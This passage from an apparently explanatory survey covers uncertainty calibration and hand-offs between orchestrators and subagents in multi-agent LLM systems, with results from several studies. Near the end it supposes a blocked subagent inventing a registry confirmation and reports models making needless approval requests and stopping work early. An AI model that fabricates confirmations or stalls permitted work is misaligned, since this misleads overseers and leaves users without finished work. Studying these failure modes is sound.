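Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, studied agreement among up to 20 agents, made by combining four small open models with five prompt styles. The agents answered questions from five benchmarks, and the group's final answer was the most common one. In one arrangement, the agents worked independently. In the others, they debated, answered in a chain in which each agent saw all earlier answers, reported to a central agent (the hub), or passed answers up a tree.

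The winning answer's vote share, the obvious measure of confidence, was too low on maths problems and too high on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. On the maths problems, independent agents that made mistakes tended to make different ones, so the winning answer was right more often than its share of the vote. On TruthfulQA, agents in a chain often settled on the same wrong answer.

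In that chain, 31.7% of the agents that had been right on their own gave a wrong answer, while 9.5% of those that had been wrong gave a right one. Average accuracy rose slightly because many more agents had been wrong to begin with. Communication probably caused only some of these changes. In the hub arrangement, every agent except the hub still answered alone, yet 23.1% of the agents that had been right on the same benchmark became wrong. Most of that must be ordinary variation between runs, so the chain's influence accounts for roughly nine percentage points of the 31.7%.

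Huang and colleagues also measured how strongly pairs of agents tended to be right or wrong together. Compared with having agents work independently, arranging them in a chain raised the correlation by 0.18, a debate by 0.12 and a hub by only 0.01. Using the same underlying model raised it by 0.10, although sharing a model explained almost none of the variation between pairs. Using the same style of prompt raised it by less than 0.01. Subagents that report only to an orchestrator resemble the hub arrangement, so if they make the same error, it is more likely because they share a model or a bad source than because they copied one another. Giving them different prompts would apparently do little to make their errors independent.

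Their calibration method, CAGE-Cal, represents each group of agents as two graphs. One describes the agents after they communicate, and the other describes the same agents answering the same question alone. Each point in a graph is an agent, with its answer and a confidence score from its token probabilities. Links join agents that communicated or that tend to succeed and fail together on similar questions. A neural network turns the graphs into two lists of numbers, $h^T$ with communication and $h^0$ without, and estimates the probability that the winning answer is right:

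$$\hat p = f\left(h^T,\; h^0,\; h^T - h^0,\; b\right),$$

where $b$ identifies the benchmark. These are the average results:

| Confidence measure | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 18.0% | 0.728 |
| Vote share, rescaled to match past accuracy | 7.0% | 0.726 |
| Best earlier trained method | 7.1% | 0.735 |
| CAGE-Cal | 5.6% | 0.836 |

Rescaling corrected most of the calibration error, but it couldn't separate good agreement from bad, because two groups with the same vote share still got about the same score. CAGE-Cal separated them much better, and it reached an AUROC of 0.822 on arrangements that were not in its training data.

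The comparison with silent agents added surprisingly little. The graph of the agents after communication gave an AUROC of 0.813 alone, and adding the graph of the silent agents raised it only to 0.819, a gain smaller than the variation between repeated runs. An engineer could therefore skip the silent run and probably keep most of the benefit. Huang and colleagues also used the scores to choose the best arrangement of agents for each question, which raised accuracy from 65.2% to 67.2% but required running all five arrangements every time.

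### Passing on the alternatives

A risk score can tell an orchestrator to doubt an answer, but not what the right answer might be instead. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, who also wrote the study of confidence laundering, therefore pass on the other candidates. For each candidate answer, one agent hands the next a weight $w_i$ and some information $h_i$ from the model's hidden states. When new evidence arrives, LProp revises the weights. In its simplest form,

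$$w_i^{\text{new}} \propto w_i\, e^{\rho_i},$$

where a trained network computes $\rho_i$ from the evidence and $h_i$. The new weights are then scaled to add up to 1. Another version also mixes in the probabilities that the model assigns from the new evidence alone.

In the supplier case, the subagent might hand over "certified" with a weight of 0.6 and "not certified" with 0.4. Suppose the registry then loads and doesn't list the supplier, and the network's response is $\rho = -1$ for "certified" and $+1$ for "not certified". The weights become 0.17 and 0.83, so the orchestrator changes its answer.

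Shi and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents. One formed its candidates from private evidence, and the other received the hand-off and some public evidence, but not the private evidence. This setup resembles a subagent and an orchestrator more than one agent's successive steps do. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of two models and four benchmarks. On one set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 0.796 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.704 for the next best method, and its final answers were also more accurate. It used 71% fewer tokens than UProp on average, although token counts don't include all the computation and memory needed to extract and store hidden states.

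The information from the hidden states seems to matter, since LProp corrected more errors than versions that passed on only probabilities or a 128-token text summary. This supports Shi and colleagues' earlier argument that one number is not enough. But LProp can move weight only among the candidates it receives and a general "other" category. For open questions, it gets its candidates from four sampled answers, so if all four make the same mistake, the right answer is not among the candidates.

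### Comparing the estimators and their requirements

SAUP and UProp performed much worse in Shi and colleagues' tests than in their original ones. Each beat the other in four of the eight combinations. On StrategyQA, SAUP scored 0.507, about the same as guessing, although its trained version had scored between 0.783 and 0.809 in the original study. On maths questions with the Mistral model, all four methods compared with LProp scored below 0.5, so the answers they rated as more doubtful were more often right. A method that works on one agent's steps may fail at a hand-off between agents, but these tests don't show that the original results were wrong, because the models and the task were different. The comparison also favours LProp, because it was trained on labelled questions of the same kind, whereas UProp needs no labels.

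The simplest estimator is an agent's own statement of its confidence. Lin and colleagues examined it in three experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, and it did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. An orchestrator may therefore learn no more from an agent's stated confidence than from its step number.

Lin and colleagues also found that averages over a whole run can hide overconfidence near the end. For example, an agent might always say it is 70% sure but be right 80% of the time in the first half of each run and 60% in the second. Its average confidence would match its average accuracy, but it would be overconfident when it was about to report. They therefore measure calibration separately at several checkpoints.

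The methods differ widely in what they need:

| Method | Tested on | What it needs | Where it is hard to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAUP | One agent's steps | Token probabilities, and labelled runs for the trained weights | Models that return only text |
| UProp | One agent's steps | Several samples at each step, over several runs | Urgent tasks, or actions that can't be repeated, such as sending a payment |
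| Liu and colleagues' formula | Separate agents | An error estimate for each agent and a record of who read what | Several agents answering the same question, if the result must be a true probability |
| Ganguly and colleagues' method | Separate agents | The same inputs, the agents' messages and labelled runs | New kinds of task, or warnings before the receiver answers |
| CAGE-Cal | Groups of separate agents | Token probabilities, labelled questions and a run without communication | Agents that each do a different part of a task |
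| LProp | Pairs of agents with separate evidence | Hidden states, scores for candidate answers and training for each model | Most models sold over the internet, or teams that mix models |

If a company's orchestrator runs on a model that returns only text, Liu and colleagues' formula is the easiest of these to use, because agents can state their confidence. But stated confidence did poorly in Lin and colleagues' experiments. In one of Liu and colleagues' own tests, the last agent's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.428, worse than guessing. Including the other agents' uncertainty raised it to 0.607, which still leaves many errors undetected. All the tests on separate agents used small open models, so these figures may not hold for today's best models.

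### What a score refers to

A score can pass through every hand-off unchanged and still mislead the reader if an agent along the way treats it as being about something else. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, a survey from April 2026, describe a statement of uncertainty with several fields:

$$u = \langle s,\, o,\, d,\, r,\, (a, c)\rangle.$$

The signal $s$ is the score itself, such as 0.9, and $o$ is what the score is about. The decision role $d$ is what someone uses the score for, and $r$ is where the score is available, for example in the system's stored data or in a message to a person. Finally, $a$ is whose uncertainty the score expresses, and $c$ is who acts on it. A typical hand-off passes on only $s$, so the next agent has to guess the rest.

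Xia and colleagues use the example of an office assistant that answers questions about company policy. An employee asks whether they can approve an exception for a contractor's laptop under the travel budget. The assistant finds rules for employees but very little about contractors, and it drafts an answer. Suppose the model's confidence score for the draft is 0.9, meaning that the draft agrees with the rules the assistant found. An employee who reads "90% confident" will probably take it as the chance that the exception is allowed, which applies the draft's score to the policy itself. The score doesn't measure how much the assistant is missing about contractors.

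A score that ranks runs well may still be unsuitable for a fixed threshold. SAUP's score might correctly put the most doubtful of 100 runs at the top of a list for someone to check, but a rule that escalates every run above 0.3 works only if 0.3 means much the same thing on different tasks. A score can also be in the wrong units. Liu and colleagues' formula needs probabilities, whereas the semantic entropy of ten different answers is about 2.3. If an engineer entered that as an agent's own risk, and the agent had no senders, the formula would return an impossible probability of 230%.

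It is harder to notice when an agent attaches a probability to a different claim, because the number still looks valid. In the supplier case, the subagent could reasonably be 95% sure that the supplier's site shows a certificate. If the orchestrator attaches that 95% to the sentence "The supplier is certified", every later calculation will treat the expired certificate as strong evidence of current certification.

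## Report formats and decision rules that preserve doubt

An orchestrator is less likely to misread a score that comes with the claim, source and date it refers to. Engineers can change the report format to include these details. They can also write rules for what the orchestrator should do when a report expresses doubt.

### The same doubt in a field and in brackets

*Explicit, Not Longer* tested whether the form of a doubt affects its chance of surviving compression. Kwon wrote 60 claims, on subjects from office projects to medicine, in two forms with the same content. In one example, a patient's son had reported that the patient was allergic to penicillin, and nobody had checked this against the records. The first form put the source and the missing check on separate lines, labelled "source" and "certainty", while the second put them in brackets after the claim.

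A model had to condense the note and seven unrelated ones into a single summary of at most 25 words, or at most 12 in a harder version. A separate call to the same model then read only the summary and judged whether the claim appeared as an established fact, appeared with its doubt, or was missing. Each claim had three trials at each length, for a total of 360 per form and model.

| Model | Doubt kept, labelled field | Doubt kept, brackets | Claims where the field did better | Claims where the brackets did better |
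|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% | 37 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% | 30 | 8 |

An earlier version with ten claims, all about office work, had shown almost no effect, and Kwon wrote the other 50 after seeing that result. To rule out a lucky choice of claims, Kwon wrote 60 more and, before testing them, publicly registered a prediction that the field would do better by 8 to 25 percentage points on Haiku. It did better by 15.6 points (28.6% against 13.1%), with better results on 38 claims and worse results on one.

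A doubt can disappear along with its claim, or the claim can survive without it. The second is more dangerous, because the orchestrator then receives what looks like a fact. Kwon's counts for Haiku separate the two:

| Form | Claim kept with its doubt | Claim kept as plain fact | Claim left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled field | 30.3% | 14.4% | 55.3% |
| Brackets | 14.4% | 22.2% | 63.3% |

Among the claims that survived, 68% of those written with fields still had their doubt, compared with 39% of those written with brackets.

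The earlier cost example shows what this difference could be worth. Suppose a subagent marks every weak answer as doubtful, and the orchestrator checks the answers that arrive with a doubt and acts on the rest. If a share $s$ of the doubts survive, the average loss per answer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[0.5 + 2s + 4.5(1-s)\bigr].$$

Trusting reports that look clean gives a loss of 1.65 with fields and 2.01 with brackets, compared with 2 for checking every answer. The orchestrator therefore gains from trusting those reports only when they use fields.

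These survival rates come from a severe limit of 25 words for eight notes, or about three words per note. At looser limits, the effect was small enough that Kwon makes no claim about it. A subagent with 1,000 tokens for its summary would probably keep far more doubts in either form. The notes were also short, invented records for an agent's memory, not subagents' reports.

### What makes a doubt survive

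Length doesn't explain the result. When Kwon padded the bracketed version with an irrelevant sentence, making it the longest form in the experiment, Haiku kept the doubt only 0.8 points more often. On Sonnet, padding reduced retention by 10.3 points according to the model judge but increased it by 5.8 according to a word-matching program, so the effect there is unclear.

Labels raised retention by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet, compared with the same information on unlabelled lines. Full sentences such as "This came from the patient's son" did about as well as labelled fields, although the test was too imprecise to show that the two are equally good. An engineer who prefers not to use labelled fields could therefore ask for plain sentences about source and certainty.

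Fields worked worst when sources disagreed. In one case, a sales team said that the Helsinki office owned a client relationship, while the account plan listed Berlin. The single source field had to hold both statements, which made it as crowded as the brackets it was meant to replace. Three of the six claims on which fields did worst involved such conflicts, and on Sonnet the average benefit of fields for these claims was about zero. A separate entry for each source might fix this, but Kwon has not tested it.

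Even with fields, the doubt was missing from the result in 70% of trials on Haiku and 44% on Sonnet. Repairing the text first doesn't seem to help. In a pilot with ten notes, Kwon had a model restore any doubt it had dropped. This changed eight notes and used 23.4% more input tokens, but it made no difference to the final results, because the model restored the doubt in brackets and the next compression removed it.

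A safer design would have the software copy the certainty fields unchanged from one report to the next and let the model condense only the rest. Nobody has tested this on orchestrators, but it avoids the step at which Kwon's doubts disappeared.

### The supplier report with fields

Kwon's format has four fields: the claim, its source, its certainty and the date to which it applies. A subagent's report also needs a place for failed steps and for questions that someone else might answer. With invented dates, the supplier report could look like this:

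| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The supplier held the required safety certificate until 30 June 2026. |
| Source | A copy of the certificate on the supplier's own website |
| Certainty | Past certification supported by the certificate; current certification unconfirmed |
| Date | Website checked on 2 December 2026 |
| Failed steps | The public registry of current holders did not load, so its contents are unknown. |
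| Open questions | Has the supplier renewed? If renewal is under way, does a lapsed certificate count? |

This version changes the claim as well as the layout, because some models in Kwon's earlier tests ignored a warning placed beside a confident sentence. The claim now states only what the evidence supports, so it would still be true if an orchestrator copied it without the other fields.

The orchestrator can also tell that its next step is to try the registry again and, if that fails, to pass the first open question to the purchasing manager.

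Software can check parts of such a report without a model. Kwon's program applies three rules. If the original text contains a hedge, the certainty field must not be "asserted". If the text names a speaker, the source field must be filled in, and if it gives a date, the date field must be too. Software could also fill in failed steps from its own log of tool errors, so the report would not rely on the subagent to include them. This might work better than an instruction to report failures, which had mixed results in Stojanovska and colleagues' study.

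None of these checks can detect whether the subagent has misunderstood its evidence. If it overlooks the expiry date and enters "certified, confirmed", the report is complete but wrong. The program's list of hedging words doesn't help here, because an expired certificate contains none of them.

### Retries triggered by varying answers

A computed signal can give an orchestrator reason to doubt an answer even when the subagent expressed no doubt. In *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen (2026) built HASSUM, a system whose orchestrator uses such signals to decide whether to accept a subagent's answer. HASSUM generates four extra answers to the same prompt and calculates two numbers.

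One is semantic entropy, which rises as the answers split into more meanings. The other is semantic density, which measures how closely the answers cluster when a program represents their meanings as points in space. For $N$ answers,

$$D = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} K\bigl(\phi(y_i), \phi(y_j)\bigr),$$

where $\phi(y_i)$ is the point for answer $i$, and $K$ is larger for points that are closer together. The orchestrator accepts an answer if the density is at least 0.8 and the entropy at most 1.1. Otherwise it usually rewords the request, gives it to another subagent or consults several at once. It repeats this until it is satisfied or reaches a fixed number of rounds.

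The entropy limit allows more disagreement than it seems to. Five answers split two, two and one between three meanings have an entropy of about 1.06, which is within the limit. They exceed it only if they have four or more different meanings. A yes-or-no question has a maximum entropy of 0.69, so a subagent that answered "certified" three times and "not certified" twice would pass unless the program also counted differences in its explanations. The density might not reveal the split either, since opposite answers can use nearly the same words. Knowlton and colleagues consider this the more dangerous kind of miss.

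They compared the system with and without the two numbers on nine sets of tasks:

| Task | Accuracy with the numbers | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 78% | 70% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41% | 19% |
| JailbreakBench (refusing disguised harmful requests) | 61% | 25% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 55% | 47% |
| MuSR (long deductions) | 74% | 73% |
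| MMLU-Pro Law (legal questions) | 55% | 56% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 93% | 96% |
| MuSiQue (questions needing several facts) | 45% | 55% |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 54% | 68% |

The gains were largest where subagents had given vague or half-committed answers. But on HotpotQA, with 500 questions, the system with the numbers got 70 fewer right. The retries there repaired few errors and often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. If a share $q$ of the answers selected for a retry are wrong, and the retry repairs a wrong answer with probability $g$ and spoils a right one with probability $b$, it raises accuracy only when

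$$q > \frac{b}{b+g}.$$

If a retry repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, more than a third of the answers selected for retry must be wrong for retrying to raise accuracy. A signal that is good at finding errors can therefore still lower accuracy if the retries are poor.

### Confident errors that pass the thresholds

One StrategyQA question asked whether the University of Pittsburgh's founder had much in common with Judith Sheindlin, a television judge. The subagent named the wrong founder. In the full system, two parts of the subagent's answer had densities of 0.75 and 0.72, so the orchestrator asked again, consulted a specialist and reached the right answer.

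When density was the only signal, the first answer scored 0.65. The orchestrator then asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation. The second answer still relied on the wrong founder but scored 0.8032, just above the limit, and the orchestrator accepted it. Short answers to a narrow question resemble one another more, so asking for brevity can raise the score without correcting the error. When entropy was the only signal, the error never triggered a retry.

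On StrategyQA, accuracy was lower with either signal alone than with neither, and highest with both. Most configurations ran only once, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

Better subagents don't solve the problem. When Knowlton and colleagues replaced the small open models with GPT-5.4, the whole system's accuracy stayed about the same (the paper gives it as both 75% and 78%). GPT-5.4's repeated answers were nearly always consistent, so the median entropy fell from 1.055 to almost 0, and the entropy limit would rarely have triggered a retry. Nearly a quarter of the system's answers were still wrong, and most of those must have looked stable. The method may therefore become less useful as models become more consistent.

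The supplier report would probably pass too, since all five answers could miss the same problem. A failed-steps field would work better here than sampling, because it records actual failures instead of inferring doubt from variation among the answers.

The method also retried some short, correct answers because they looked uncertain, and the retries made the result worse. In one legal question, the orchestrator kept asking the same subagent about a side issue until it ran out of rounds, and it never returned to the original question. Even without retries, the method requires a lot of extra generation, since each answer needs four more.

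### Clarifying questions at the hand-off

Asking a targeted question often takes less work than attempting the whole task again. *AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a small model that inspects each message between agents and decides whether to ask a question before the message goes through. If so, it chooses which agent to ask and writes the question.

They first had annotators examine 824 logs, message by message, and sort the errors into four types:

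| Type | Share | Example of a useful question |
|---|---|---|
| Signal corruption (a wrong value or damaged result) | 36.8% | Where does this figure come from? |
| Data gap (a missing detail or condition) | 29.1% | Which unit applies? |
| Referential drift (agents use a name for different things) | 27.3% | Which of the two files do you mean? |
| Capability gap (the task went to an unsuitable agent) | 6.8% | Which agent should do this calculation? |

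Withheld information made up 0.85% of failures in MAST, compared with 29.1% for data gaps. The categories differ because data gaps also include unintentional omissions. Still, the difference in rates is some evidence that annotators find more losses when they inspect individual messages than when they label a whole run.

The small model first learned from examples in which a stronger model had decided whether to ask. Reinforcement learning then taught it when a question was worthwhile. It gained a point if its question left nothing more to clarify at that hand-off, lost a point if another question was needed, and lost more for asking repeatedly. It also received a reward when the team's final answer was right. In general terms, the training aims to solve

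$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}[U] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le B,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the small model's settings, $U$ for success at the task, $C$ for the cost of the questions and $B$ for the budget.

AgentAsk raised accuracy by 4.69% at best across five benchmarks and kept the extra cost and delay below 10%. The gain is modest, but so is the extra cost compared with generating four additional answers for every subagent.

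A question can recover only information that its recipient has or can look up. If AgentAsk asked the supplier subagent whether the certificate was current, the subagent could check the expiry date and correct its report. It couldn't say whether the supplier had renewed it, so that question would have to go to the registry, the supplier or the manager.

In the simplest arrangement in *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, the main agent cannot send follow-up instructions, so it discovers a misunderstanding only when the result comes back. AgentAsk needs an agent that is still available to answer, so a system whose subagents end after one report would have to run the check before the subagent closes, or reopen the subagent's saved record.

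### Evidence for deciding to stop or retry

An orchestrator also needs to know when to abandon a task or reassign it. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) studied 147 incidents on a platform where agents write, test and repair software, and derived a requirement it calls evidence adequacy. The requirement applies to such decisions about delegated work and doesn't prescribe what a subagent's report must contain. The evidence behind a decision must be able to change when the work changes, concern the thing it is used to judge, and give the same result when repeated under identical conditions.

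One incident shows why the ability to change matters. The platform stopped any agent that seemed to make no progress for three rounds, and measured progress by the name of the failed check. That name stayed the same whether the agent had fixed four faults or none. In one run, a component went from crashing, to failing five tests, to failing two, and the platform then abandoned it. All six components had worked at the run's peak, but only three did at the end.

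In the opposite failure, an agent made the same call 54 times in eleven minutes until a person stopped it. Every call succeeded, so a rule that checked for errors could not detect the repetition.

Shaikh and colleagues also require that a signal distinguish between situations that differ, which they call identity adequacy. In the supplier case, a rule that accepts a report whenever the subagent finds a certificate would fail, because a valid certificate and an expired one produce the same signal. A better rule would compare the expiry date with today's date.

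The most surprising finding was that checks themselves caused many failures. In twelve incidents, a check rejected correct work, and the agent used up its attempts trying to satisfy it. In the worst case, the rules prevented an agent from reading or changing the one file that contained the fault. The agent took 107 turns, and none of its changes were accepted. In another case, a test sent requests to a finished program without the required login information. The program correctly refused them, and the agent spent about an hour on six futile rounds of repair.

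Before each start, the platform now runs thirteen of its checks on work known to be correct, and it won't start if any check rejects that work. This takes about 36 milliseconds. If a check gives different results under the same conditions, the platform sets the result aside instead of rerunning the check until it passes.

Enforcing report fields is likely to cause similar trouble. If a system rejects every supplier report that lacks confirmation from the registry, a subagent can't finish while the registry is down and may eventually invent a confirmation. The system therefore has to accept "unresolved" as a final entry.

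The study does not measure how much the new rules help. The team diagnosed its own incidents, with no comparison group, on one platform that was changing for other reasons. That platform also checks agents' work unusually strictly, so a platform with fewer checks would probably block less correct work but let more errors through.

### Reporting and checking in a team of 1,000

Anthropic's current practice relies heavily on checks outside the agents. Zhang, Peng and colleagues gave one lead agent 999 helpers for their reproduction of the Fermat proof. They told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask it about unclear tasks. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in the common database.

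Each helper tested its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and submitted it to a grader, so no agent had to rely on a helper's claim that a proof was correct. The team also had a list of 60 statements to prove, so it was clear what remained. A classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor later reviewed every action, but these two controls were meant for security, not to preserve doubt.

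The run took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the eleven-day run that produced the first such proof. The second team started with 47 results from the earlier proof, so reporting practices can't account for all of the saving. Early attempts at the original proof failed because agents lost track of the project's state, which suggests that a shared record of unfinished work is important in teams of this size.

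A proof checker can't check whether a formal statement means what a mathematician intended, so a correct proof of the wrong statement still passes. Anthropic reports that in the earlier run, agents checked one another's statements as well as proving them. Most delegated work has no automatic check equivalent to Lean. A program can compare the expiry date on the supplier's certificate with today's date, but no program can decide whether an unusual contract is too risky.

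Asking the lead can also create a bottleneck. If 5% of the 999 helpers had a question at once, the lead would face about 50 questions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* lists needless requests for approval and unnecessary subagents among the problems users may see. It also warns that the model sometimes stops early and returns a list of remaining work, more often at lower thinking settings, and it recommends the lowest setting for fast subagents. An orchestrator using these subagents therefore needs to read any list of unfinished work as part of the result.

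### The case for fewer subagents

A system can reduce the loss of doubt between agents by using fewer hand-offs. If each hand-off independently preserves a doubt with probability 0.8, the doubt survives three hand-offs only $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$ of the time.

jxnl.co's *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025) gives the argument of Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes programming agents. He compares splitting a task between agents to a game of telephone. If one agent builds the background of a simple game and another builds the bird that flies through it, the two parts may not fit together, because each agent made decisions that the other didn't know about.

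Neubig's *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* makes a similar case, based on his experience with OpenHands, a framework for programming agents. He argues that a single agent needs only one good general model, one set of actions and one way of prompting it. He cites GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 as models that already had a broad range of abilities. Today's models are much more capable, which strengthens that part of his argument.

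Anthropic's *Building agents* likewise advises folding many subagents back into the main agent. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives a more general reason to review decisions about using subagents. It argues that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do alone, and that these become outdated as models improve. For example, a company may have added a subagent because an older model lost track of information in long documents, and kept it after newer models no longer had that problem.

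*When one agent beats your multi-agent system* (nextgenoperator, 2026) reports that Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford gave one agent the same computing budget as a team, and the single agent matched or beat the team. This gives some support to Ao and colleagues' theorem, from which we would expect such a result when the extra agents bring no new evidence and the single agent can handle all the material.

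A single agent can't always handle all the material. *The Orchestrator's Tax* reports that when an orchestrator was asked to check on its agents, a tool copied one agent's full transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the main conversation. The same thing happened at the next check. One main purpose of giving a subagent a separate context is to keep such material out of the main conversation.

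Some jobs are also too large to do one step at a time. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a 100,000-line compiler that can compile the Linux kernel. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. He did not compare the team with one agent working alone. Still, a task like this divides into many parts that software can test, so it depends much less on what agents say about their own work.

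A single agent can also lose uncertainty, because it has to condense its own notes once its context fills up. Kwon's experiment tested that kind of loss. Merging ten subagents into one agent could therefore replace ten hand-offs with several rounds of compression. Using a single agent helps most when the evidence is short. For the supplier question, the orchestrator could have read the one certificate and one registry page itself, but a search through 500 contracts would justify a subagent.

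### Catches, costs and needless interruptions

The measures catch different errors, so the figures in this comparison don't rank them on a single scale.

| Measure | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost | Needless interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fields | Doubts and failures that the subagent or its software recorded | Evidence the subagent misread | A slightly longer report | None, unless software rejects valid reports |
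| Retries when answers vary | Vague or unstable answers | Errors repeated in every answer | Four extra answers each time, plus retries | Enough to lower accuracy on some tasks |
| AgentAsk | Missing details, confused names and doubtful values | Facts that no agent has | Under 10% more cost and delay, plus training | Training penalises repeated questions |
| Agent Mesh's evidence rules | Loops and false signs of failure | Errors that no check covers | Building and testing the checks | Twelve recorded cases of blocked correct work |
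| Outside graders | Results that software can prove wrong | Correct work on the wrong question | A reliable test for each result | Few if the test is sound |
| Fewer subagents | Losses between agents | Losses when one agent condenses its notes | Longer contexts and less parallel work | None |

For most systems, fields are the sensible place to start, because they add little overhead and the other measures can use them. The orchestrator can use a recorded failure to identify which step to repeat, and an open question to identify whom to ask. Sampling-based retries need testing on the system's own tasks first, because the same thresholds more than doubled accuracy on TruthfulQA but reduced it by 14 points on HotpotQA.

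Rules that let subagents interrupt a human manager need a much lower rate of false alarms than a test on one subagent might suggest. If each of 40 subagents raises a needless question 10% of the time, the manager receives four per task on average, and at least one in 98.5% of tasks. To keep half of all tasks free of needless questions, the rate for each subagent must be below about 1.7%. An orchestrator can reduce the number of questions that reach the manager by first sending each one to whichever agent or database could answer it.
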